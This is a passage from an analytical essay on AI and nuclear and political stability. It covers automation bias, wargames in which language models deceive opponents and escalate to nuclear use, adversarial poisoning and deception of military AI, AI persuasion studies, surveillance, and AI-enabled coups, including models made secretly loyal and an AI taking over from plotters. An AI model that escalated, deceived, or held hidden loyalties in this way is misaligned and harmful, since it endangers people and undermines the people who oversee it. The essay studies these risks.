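The satellites reported only five missiles, and Petrov expected a real first strike to involve far more. An overall rate of false alarms leaves out that information. If an alarm in a crisis has a 99 per cent chance of being genuine before the number of missiles is considered, but a false alarm is a hundred times as likely as a real attack to show just five, the chance of a real attack falls to about 50 per cent. An AI system could also take the number of missiles into account if its developers had thought to include it.

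A second sensor offers better protection against false alarms. If satellites and ground radar each raise a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and their errors are independent, both will do so on the same day about once in 100 million days. AI that merges data from the two could weaken this protection, because one software mistake might affect the analysis of both.

### Too much trust and too little

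Other people might not doubt a machine's warning as Petrov did. Automation bias is the tendency to trust machines too much and leave them judgements that people are better placed to make. In 2003, crews of American Patriot missile batteries trusted a system that misidentified friendly aircraft, and they shot down a British and an American jet. Horowitz also cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored a system with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

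A more accurate warning system can make a country less safe if the officers who check its alarms become less likely to question them. Suppose an old system raises ten false alarms in a decade and the officers catch nine. Its replacement raises only three, but the officers trust it more and catch only one. The new system raises 70 per cent fewer false alarms, but two reach the country's leaders instead of one.

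Horowitz expects trust in a new military technology to go through three periods. At first, enthusiasm exceeds the technology's performance, and automation bias is most dangerous. Accidents and disappointments then lead to a trust gap, in which people trust the technology less than its performance warrants. In the last period, which he calls calibration, expectations come to match performance as people gain experience.

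Too little trust in new technology also causes harm. Union generals in the American Civil War were slow to adopt breech-loading and repeating rifles, which probably made their army less effective. In a nuclear crisis, officers might ignore an AI system that had correctly identified an alarm as false. But Horowitz thinks a little distrust could be useful in missile warning, because people would keep checking the system's output.

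His account explains why writers disagree about AI and nuclear risk, since the same system could be dangerous in one period and helpful in another. But officers' trust in nuclear warning systems may never become well calibrated. They can learn from experience how often a system raises false alarms, but they cannot learn how well it recognises a real attack unless one happens. Developers also replace AI models so often that experience with one may be a poor guide to the next. Horowitz recommends training and education, which seem especially useful because he and Lauren Kahn found that people who know only a little about AI tend to be overconfident in it.

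Horowitz predicts that states that feel vulnerable will take the greatest risks with automation. A state that is confident its weapons would survive an attack can wait for more evidence before deciding whether an alarm is genuine, so it has little to gain from a fast but unreliable system. A less secure state, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may find automation more tempting. Horowitz connects Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear bombers and in Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, with its weakness in conventional forces.

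Perimeter suggests that a state needs to be confident that its chain of command, as well as its weapons, would survive an attack. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, but it feared that an American strike would kill everyone who could order their use. Horowitz's prediction also implies that a state may automate its warning system if a rival gets much better at tracking its hidden submarines or launchers.

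### How AI could make a crisis safer

Better warning could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. A state that trusts its sensors to detect a real attack has less reason to act on weak evidence. Extra minutes also help leaders reason carefully instead of reacting on instinct. Unlike people on night shifts, an algorithm does not get tired, angry or bored. Outside a crisis, AI could search a state's own command systems for weaknesses, or help verify arms control agreements by finding nuclear sites in satellite images.

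AI might also keep leaders from misreading a rival. Suppose a government sees a 20 per cent chance that a military exercise is cover for an attack, which was the threshold for striking first in the earlier example of a highly effective first strike. An AI system checks thousands of reports for signs that the rival is preparing for war, such as leaders moving to shelters, and finds none. If finding none is five times as likely for a genuine exercise as for a disguised attack, the chance of an attack falls to about 5 per cent. A human staff could do the same work, but perhaps not before the leader had to decide.

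VRYAN was meant to help with a similar judgement, but it made Soviet fears worse. A system designed to detect only signs of an attack will usually find some, while one also designed to give equal weight to signs of peace could reassure leaders if they believe it.

Another reason for optimism, according to Horowitz, is that armed forces want their systems to work and leaders want to control escalation. Both have good reason to avoid handing nuclear warning to software they cannot test properly. He does not assume that they will always behave sensibly, but he thinks many pessimistic arguments require them to ignore their own interests. AI will also benefit some rivals more than others. Schwartz and Horowitz note that it adds less to early warning when the enemy has a small arsenal, because there is less data to process.

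The argument that AI advice stabilises a crisis is strongest when the AI gives people more evidence and more time to examine it, and much weaker when a military uses the same software to give itself less time to decide.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

If officials ask large language models for advice, the models' own tendencies will matter. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

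On each turn, both sides chose an action at the same time from a list of 30, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and could lie. The program sometimes replaced a nuclear move with a more extreme one, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident. A side won outright by gaining enough territory. Twelve games had a deadline, and the other nine could last up to 40 turns.

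Every game included nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert or making a show of weapons. In 95 per cent of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76 per cent, at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear strike. The rates for each model are lower because often only one side went that far:

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
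|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice because the accident rule made its chosen moves more extreme. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

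GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. It lost every game against another model when there was no deadline, but won six out of eight when there was. In one game it was restrained for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on the 19th, just before time ran out. Payne suspects that safety training made the model reluctant to escalate until it faced certain defeat, but he acknowledges that outsiders cannot prove this. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference.

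The rules encouraged escalation by awarding territory to whichever side took the more extreme action. The wider the gap between the two actions, the more territory that side gained, although nuclear combat also destroyed forces on both sides. A real leader who used a nuclear weapon would receive no such automatic reward. The instructions also described one of the leaders as unpredictable and very willing to take risks. The high rates of nuclear use are therefore poor estimates of what the models would recommend in a real crisis.

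No humans played Payne's games, so they cannot show whether people would have been more careful. A 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne summarises, compared language models with national security experts in a scenario about a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and the scenario's wording strongly affected them. Those models are now very old. In another wargame, described by Schwartz and Horowitz, human groups could exploit a weakness in the enemy's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. That is far below the rates in Payne's games, but the rules were too different for a fair comparison.

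Payne's models played the leaders themselves, whereas a real model would probably advise a leader, who could reject its advice. The models' refusal to make concessions would still matter, because a leader might never consider a compromise that the model left off its list of options. Officials could partly solve this by telling the model to include a compromise. The effect of deadlines would be harder to deal with, since a model that gives cautious advice in a test without a deadline might give very different advice in a crisis that has one. Developers have since released newer models, which officials would also need to test under time pressure.

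### When an enemy deceives the system

An adversary might make an AI system give bad advice by hacking it, poisoning its training data, or manipulating its sensor inputs. Many experts in a 2018 RAND study feared that an adversary could subvert even a very capable AI in these ways.

RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), commissioned by the British foreign ministry, uses five scenarios to examine how attacks on AI could affect strategic stability. It finds that such attacks may favour the offence, and that a state's defences can lose credibility if others merely believe its AI is vulnerable. It also warns that an attack on a conventional command system could accidentally affect a nuclear one where the two are connected.

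Their most important finding for a crisis is that a deceived system can look like a broken one. If an image classifier suddenly stops finding launchers at a rival's base, the launchers may have left, snow may have caused the software to fail, or the rival may have deceived the software. The government should worry about an attack in the first case and have an engineer fix the software in the second.

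Making the classifier more reliable does not remove the problem, because a government might react more strongly to an accidental failure when such failures are rare. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the rival will disable the classifier during a crisis, and a 10 per cent chance that it will fail by accident if it is not attacked. A failure then has about a 17 per cent chance of being an attack. If engineers reduce the chance of accidental failure to 0.5 per cent, failures become much rarer, but each has about an 80 per cent chance of being an attack.

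The other side may be just as confused. In Payne's simulation, 86 per cent of games included at least one accidental escalation, and the opponent saw only the action, not whether it was intended. A state whose AI had malfunctioned could say so, but its rival might not believe it.

It is uncertain how often such attacks would succeed. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) examined attempts to hide objects from American military AI and found many of them infeasible because the attacker would need too much knowledge or impractical access to the system. But hiding an object is a different task from creating a false alarm. Better AI may also have made the necessary knowledge easier to obtain since 2022.

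The European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* notes that making AI more resistant to failure often reduces its performance, and that fixing one weakness may make others worse. A military might have to choose between a warning system that performs excellently in tests and one that performs slightly worse but is harder to fool.

RAND recommends reviews after serious incidents, channels for communicating with rivals, and fallback options for when AI fails. A review would come too late for the crisis in which the failure occurred. A channel would let a leader ask the rival about a strange signal, although the rival might lie. A fallback that works without AI would give the leader another source to check while engineers looked for the fault, but only if crews still practised using it.

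## Persuasion, surveillance and political stability within states

Deterrence assumes a government that controls its forces and expects to remain in charge of them. AI could weaken such a government, or strengthen its hold on power, through civilian tasks such as talking to voters and listening to phone calls. Political stability depends on peaceful transfers of power, so an AI system that helps a challenger win a fair election leaves it intact. Stability is at risk if the losers reject the result or if a ruler no longer needs to hold elections.

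### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether their partner was an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

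The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most returned for a second attempt after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
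| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI won mainly because it wrote more and replied faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at identifying false claims.

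The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the participants who answered again, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

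This is good evidence that AI surpasses expert humans at persuading strangers by text. It doesn't cover speech, face-to-face meetings or friends who trust one another. The software also stopped people from pasting in prepared answers, which a real campaign would use.

### From a conversation to a vote

Unlike voters, the participants were paid to pay attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, showed 8,253 people an advertisement offering a dollar to chat with an AI about politics. Only 73 of them wrote at least two messages. Commercial campaigns in 2026 had similar results, with about one contact in a hundred leading to a conversation. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, which sells AI texting, told Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, that his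 firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations.

If one voter in a hundred had a conversation as persuasive as those in the experiments, average opinion across the electorate would move by 0.13 points at first and by about 0.02 points some months later. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that studies of mass persuasion should measure how many people a message reaches as well as how strongly it persuades them.

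Chen and colleagues estimated that an AI chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. The comparison depends on how much of the effect measured in a survey would last in real life. They assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect but that advertisements would keep only 1 per cent, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. The median estimate was 14 per cent, which would bring the cost of advertisements down to about $7 per persuaded voter. They also used much older models that were only about as persuasive as the advertisements, but a model three times as persuasive would still cost $16 to $25 per persuaded voter.

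Opinions about a candidate are harder to change than opinions about an unfamiliar policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Conversations in the US experiment moved support by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). On a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits. Two or three points is still a lot for one conversation, since political advertising usually shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point.

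Persuading people to act is also different from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions under their own names. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had disagreed with the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with it.

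That second result may matter more for political stability than the changes of opinion. Enough people who are already angry can create a mass protest by turning up on the same day, even if most people's opinions don't change. Still, signing a petition takes a minute and carries little risk, so the experiment can't show whether AI could persuade people to face the police.

Several campaigns have tried AI on real voters. Before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, a group supporting Chris Taylor texted more than a million voters and had over 10,000 AI conversations in less than three weeks, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. Taylor won by a large margin, but the chatbot can't have contributed much to it, because even a 3-point effect on 10,000 people that carried over fully to voting would amount to about 300 votes.

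The US midterm elections in November were a larger test, though mostly of AI-generated videos rather than conversations. Spending on AI-made advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that over 90 per cent of this spending supported Republicans. The Democrats still won a landslide, as many polls had predicted. Strategists thought many of the advertisements were too absurd to work. That is plausible, but nobody randomly assigned voters to see the videos, so the Republicans might have done slightly worse without them.

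Rival campaigns can also use similar models, so their efforts will partly cancel out. Hackenburg and Wagner's team point out that even with equal access, the companies that supply the models would still have power because they can decide which positions a model will argue for. That power would be largest if most campaigns depended on one or two suppliers.

AI might damage political stability without changing any votes. Once people know that AI can make convincing fake audio and video (deepfakes), a politician can dismiss genuine evidence as fake, and a losing candidate can blame deepfakes for the defeat. NHPR cites a survey in which 61 per cent of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the midterms. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher quoted by CNA, considers the slow loss of trust in institutions a bigger threat than changed votes. However, the survey doesn't show that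 concern about deepfakes makes people reject election results, and the midterms passed without major disruption.

### Surveillance without enough listeners

Repressive states have always had to choose whom to watch, because watching takes labour. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 staff and perhaps 180,000 informers for a population of 16 million. Together they made up about one person in 60, and they still could not follow everyone.

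If 50 million adults in a country each spend half an hour a day on the phone, listening to all their calls would take over three million people working eight-hour shifts. Software can transcribe the calls and search them for particular subjects. It can also use phone locations to work out who meets whom, and match faces in protest photographs to identity cards. Its most important feature, as with the image classifier that searches for missile launchers, is that it is cheap enough to run on all the available data.

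AI surveillance could have a large effect on protest, because protests depend on a few people who move first. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people. One will riot whatever the others do, another will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on up to the last, who waits for 99. Everybody ends up rioting. But if the police quietly detain the person who would have joined second, the first rioter stays alone, because everyone else is waiting for at least two. A state that can identify such people in advance needs very little visible force to prevent a protest from spreading.

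Two studies of China suggest that digital surveillance strengthens a regime. The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found in 2023 that local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. Where they had bought more, weather that would normally favour protests led to fewer of them. In 2021 the political scientist Xu Xu found that digital surveillance was associated with more arrests of political activists and less spending on public goods. He argues that a government has to keep the whole population fairly content when it can't identify its opponents. If surveillance lets it identify them, it may arrest them instead, which makes the regime more secure but leaves its people worse off.

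These studies can't establish how much advanced AI would add, since they cover older technology and one unusually capable state. Accuracy also remains a problem. Suppose that in a country of 50 million adults, one in 10,000 is organising against the government, which makes 5,000 organisers. Software that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else will list 4,500 organisers and about 500,000 other people. A ruthless government might accept those errors and stop everyone on the list from travelling. But threats work only if people who obey are left alone, and this policy would punish about half a million people who had obeyed.

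AI surveillance may also make it harder for rulers to learn what people think. The economist Ronald Wintrobe described a "dictator's dilemma", in which the more people fear a ruler, the less he can believe their expressions of support. Another economist, Timur Kuran, argued in 1991 that the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone because people had hidden their real views. In one survey four months after the Berlin Wall fell, only 5 per cent of East Germans said they had expected a peaceful revolution. If AI listens to every call, people will be careful about what they say, and the government may end up with worse information even though it has far more data.

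AI could partly solve this by relying on behaviour that is harder to fake, such as what people read late at night or which neighbours they avoid. But officials still have to report the findings to the ruler, and those who fear bad news can adjust the software or choose its data, as the operators of the Soviet VRYAN program did. Surveillance may therefore make small protests rarer while leaving the ruler unprepared for a large one. No one has yet shown that AI has had this effect.

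### Replacing people who can refuse

Surveillance also helps a ruler watch his own officers, but he still needs them to carry out his orders. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Its members still met and voted within hours to end it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively.

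Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this protection. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Anyone who seizes or abuses power needs the cooperation of many people, who can refuse.
2. AI will be able to do much of those people's work, and will surpass top experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack.
3. A few people could control the most capable systems.
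4. Courts, legislatures and rival forces would not detect the plan or stop it in time.

They describe three ways in which the third premise could come true. A head of state could insist that military AI obey him personally. The leaders of an AI company could make its models secretly loyal to them, and that loyalty would persist after the government deployed the models. Or a small group could have sole access to the best systems and use them to plan. The authors think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that established democracies are also at risk.

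Automating only part of a military might make a coup easier. Suppose a coup needs 20 military units to obey, and each has a 90 per cent chance of doing so. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12 per cent. If machines that always obey replace 15 of the units, the chance rises to about 59 per cent.

However, real units watch one another, and many coups have succeeded because most of the army waited to see who would win. The human check in the first premise is therefore weaker than the calculation suggests, though it sometimes works, as it did in South Korea.

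The second premise is the hardest to satisfy with superiority in a single domain. A language model can draft decrees and run a payroll, but holding the television station and arresting the opposition would take large numbers of reliable armed robots or willing soldiers. A system that was superhuman only at cyber attack might disable a government's communications, but the plotters would still have to persuade people to obey them afterwards.

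Competition makes the third premise, sole access, less likely. Several companies have models of similar strength, and open-weight models have recently trailed the best by months, at least on cyber tasks. Other institutions could use those models to look for a plot. Sole access would last longer if automated research let one project get far ahead, so this premise depends on the same acceleration as the claim that AI will suddenly shift the military balance.

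AI could also be better than people at refusing illegal orders. If every military system ran on a model that reliably did so, thousands of machines would reject a coup plotter's orders. But a flaw in the model would affect all of them, and anyone who could retrain it could make them all obey illegal orders. The protection would depend on letting several independent bodies inspect the model and ensuring that no single person could change it.

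The plotter would also have to trust the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the argument on the forum LessWrong, argues that someone who used AI to seize power would have few people left to control the AI, so an AI with its own aims could easily take over instead. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, though an overconfident one might not consider it.

No coup is known to have used AI in place of soldiers, so the argument remains a forecast. It is most persuasive as a warning about what governments should avoid building, because it is much easier to check whose orders military software follows before a president depends on it than afterwards.

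### How domestic trouble could spread abroad

Insecure leaders sometimes fight foreign wars to stay in power. Argentina's military government faced a large protest on 30 March 1982 and invaded the Falkland Islands three days later, although it had begun planning the invasion months earlier, so the protest wasn't the original cause. Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans studied leaders across many countries and found in 2011 that those who risked removal by force were more likely to start international conflicts than those who risked losing office peacefully. If AI made coups more likely, it could therefore make wars more likely.

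In the commitment model, a declining state fights to avoid a worse bargain later, so a leader at risk of losing office may in some cases be less inclined to fight. In the earlier example of a sudden fall in power, with moderate war costs, the state fights only if it values the next period at more than about 63 per cent of the present one. A leader with an even chance of losing office before then would value it at less than that, and would prefer to take the good terms available today. This reverses if he expects victory to keep him in power.

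AI persuasion could also weaken alliances. An ally's promise to fight deters an attack only if its government can get the public to support fighting. A rival could use AI to argue against the alliance for years, and repeated conversations might have a more lasting effect than the single conversations in the experiments. This is conjecture. In 2026 the covert campaigns that researchers found had trouble reaching anyone. CNA reports that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew attention mostly from within their own circles. A Russian operation called Doppelgänger produced more than 150,000 posts, but that count does not measure how many people read them.

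Governments may react strongly even when interference has little measurable effect. In December 2016 the United States expelled 35 Russian diplomats, partly over interference in its presidential election. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign that they linked to a foreign state. Neither government treated the interference as an armed attack, but NATO said in its 2022 strategy that hybrid operations, which combine methods such as disinformation and cyber attacks, could reach that level.

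AI makes such a reaction more likely to be mistaken, because small groups can now run campaigns that would once have suggested state backing. A government that overestimates AI's power to persuade may also mistake a campaign that hardly anyone noticed for an existential threat.

*Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the British government, stresses how uncertain AI's strategic effects are, but lists deepfakes among the most important risks because they could worsen political problems and distort military decisions in a crisis. In March 2022, hackers placed a fake video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. The video was crude, Ukraine had warned people to expect one, and Zelensky quickly denied it. A more convincing fake of a leader announcing a nuclear launch would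 be much more dangerous if the other side had ten minutes to decide how to respond and could not reach that leader.

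## How rival states respond to an expected AI lead

A state can react to a rival's AI lead even if nobody has shown that the lead exists. Premise 4 of the argument for instability requires only that the state suspects its rival has made a gain, and premise 5 requires that it then has reason to strike, sabotage or take risks. China's nuclear forces are the best public test of both premises because China has far fewer warheads than the United States and hides many of them, and its military researchers have written at length about American AI.

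### What Chinese researchers fear

Chinese researchers warn that AI could help US forces find, track and strike China's missiles faster, according to *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). The article summarises the findings of Chris Buckley of The New York Times, who in November 2026 reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and interviewed experts and former US officials. Two researchers from the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision process from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. UDN's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？* ("Are China's 620 warheads at risk?"), a Taiwanese account of the review, describes this as a hypothetical scenario.

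Whether saving this time would threaten China depends on the kind of attack. A president who has planned a first strike has already made the main decision, so a faster process gains little. Speed matters more against a mobile launcher that satellites have just spotted. Suppose the launcher drives at 60 km an hour and the missile takes 10 minutes to arrive. Cutting the decision time from 15 minutes to 90 seconds reduces the distance the launcher can cover before impact from up to 25 km to up to 11.5 km, which shrinks the area where it could be by almost four-fifths. With a 30-minute flight, the area shrinks by about half.

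Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, similarly told the Times that China fears the United States could strike as soon as any weapon leaves its hiding place or starts to move. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University worries about a combination of AI reconnaissance, precise weapons and missile defence. Chinese analysts have also written about AI-enabled cyber attacks that could disrupt nuclear infrastructure, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute.

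Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* reports that two Chinese military institutes warned in 2026 that AI in China's own forces could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command.

All this is evidence of fear of an American capability, not evidence that the capability exists. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) notes that the review does not show that AI can already locate China's missiles and contains no official Chinese statement. Military researchers everywhere have reason to emphasise threats that justify larger budgets. A hundred studies also cannot show how many officers share the concern, or whether Xi Jinping does. Sun says the risks weigh heavily in Beijing's strategic thinking, but he is an academic rather than a commander.

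The evidence therefore supports the weaker form of premise 4. Chinese specialists suspect that the United States is gaining an advantage, and the technical limits on finding missiles have not reassured them.

### Why China is building more weapons

China has about 620 nuclear warheads and may have about 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia each deploy around 1,800 and hold more in storage. China has built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts, and in July 2026 it tested a long-range missile from a submarine.

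AI probably did not start this build-up. Xi began expanding the nuclear force about ten years ago, and outside researchers found the new silo fields in satellite photographs in 2021, before the recent surge in AI. China had older reasons to worry about its ability to retaliate, especially American missile defence. ECNS's *China, Russia urge nuclear-weapon states to abandon Cold War mentality* (2025) describes a joint statement in which the two governments objected to Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence system, and to American research into destroying missiles before launch.

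Zhao (2024), a specialist on China's nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, attributes much of China's nuclear build-up to political rather than technical causes. In his account, Chinese leaders see a larger arsenal as a source of general strength against a hostile United States, whatever its exact military use. If so, better evidence that China's missiles could survive an attack would do little to slow the build-up.

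The silos are weak evidence that China fears AI detection, because satellites can already spot them. China could leave some empty so that an attacker wouldn't know which ones hold missiles, but the silos mainly increase the number of targets. An attacker that aimed two warheads at each of 320 silos would need 640, more than a third of the warheads the United States deploys.

A larger Chinese force also affects countries outside the American-Chinese contest. India has to plan for Chinese missiles whatever their original purpose, and Pakistan in turn plans for India's. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a study for SIPRI, examines India alongside China and the United States.

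AI may still affect how far the build-up goes. The Times suggested that fear of American AI could make China less willing to limit its arsenal. China already refuses three-way arms-reduction talks with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*, so no agreed limits remain for China to join.

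### Four ways to respond

A state that expects a rival to gain a lead in AI can make its weapons harder to destroy, prepare to fire them sooner, improve its own AI, or attack the rival's. These responses differ greatly in cost and in their consequences if the lead never appears.

| Response | Cost and time | Main danger | If the lead never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| More or better-hidden weapons | High for new weapons, lower for hiding | The rival builds more too | The state has weapons it did not need |
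| Launch on warning | Moderate, over several years | Nuclear war by mistake | The danger remains without the benefit |
| Faster AI development | Very high, over many years | The rival speeds up, and both cut corners | Civilian uses repay some of the cost |
| Sabotage or preventive attack | Low for covert sabotage, potentially catastrophic for an open attack | Retaliation | The state has attacked a harmless project |

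Building more weapons is an expensive way to offset better detection. Suppose an American first strike would destroy 90 per cent of China's 620 warheads, leaving 62. If AI raised that share to 95 per cent, China would need 1,240 warheads to still have 62 left, which is more than it is forecast to have in 2030. If China hid its weapons better and brought the share back down to 90 per cent, it would need no new warheads. Hiding weapons also threatens nobody, so it is the safest of the responses, although a state can never be sure that it is working.

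A state that launches on warning fires its missiles before an incoming attack lands, so it does not matter whether the enemy knows where they are. In December 2025 the US Department of Defense reported that China was developing an "early warning counterstrike" posture of this kind. China's satellites could reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. That would leave roughly 26 minutes to respond to a missile with a 30-minute flight, but only about six for a 10-minute flight from a nearby submarine.

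In its account of the Times review, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan connects the 90-second scenario to a choice between launching on warning and losing the arsenal. The connection is weaker than it seems, because faster American decisions would not make American missiles fly faster. China would have as long to respond as before once a launch began, but it might lose the time before the launch, when signs of American preparations could have alerted it.

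Launching on warning carries a continuing risk of launching by mistake. Suppose it adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistaken launch each year, or about 3 per cent over 30 years. If a leader puts the yearly chance of a disarming attack at 1 in 10,000, the posture would cause ten nuclear wars for each one it could prevent. It makes sense only for a leader who thinks such an attack is much more likely, so an exaggerated fear of American AI would itself be dangerous.

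China is also developing its own military AI. The Japan Times' *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025) reports on a review of hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records that found a systematic effort to use AI for military advantage. One result is a vehicle from the state-owned arms maker Norinco that runs on a DeepSeek model and can support combat operations at 50 km an hour. The force that controls most of China's nuclear missiles is studying how AI could help the missiles evade defences. This could work even if China trails the United States at some tasks, as long as its AI is good enough at planning decoys and getting warheads through.

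China's biggest obstacle to catching up with the United States is a lack of computing power. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026) quotes a Chinese executive who said the loss of access left China's AI model industry in a precarious position. Such controls may preserve the American lead, but they make the other three responses more attractive to China.

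American leaders have given China further reason to expect the worst. President Trump said in September that the United States led by at least a year and perhaps two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November he added, "Whoever wins SI wins", using the initials of his preferred term, "super intelligence". The UK AI Security Institute estimated a much smaller gap on cyber tasks, with open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailing by four to seven months. A rival has more to fear if it believes Trump's claim than if it relies on the institute's estimate.

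In the early 1960s, American officials considered preventive action to stop China from getting the bomb, including air strikes and covert sabotage. President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first weapon the next month. The Americans accepted a nuclear-armed China even though they expected a serious shift in power and had overwhelming military superiority. Israel did carry out a preventive attack when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger and more secret nuclear programme.

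### A proposal to deter by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, no state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI because each knows its rivals would disable the project. They think this already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

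Their argument starts from the fear that a rival's superintelligence would be intolerable. The rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it, in which case everyone might suffer. A threatened state would therefore have a strong reason to act. But leaders won't take serious risks to prevent superintelligence unless they believe in it. The Chinese studies in the Times review show concern about missiles, a narrower fear that may call for narrower remedies.

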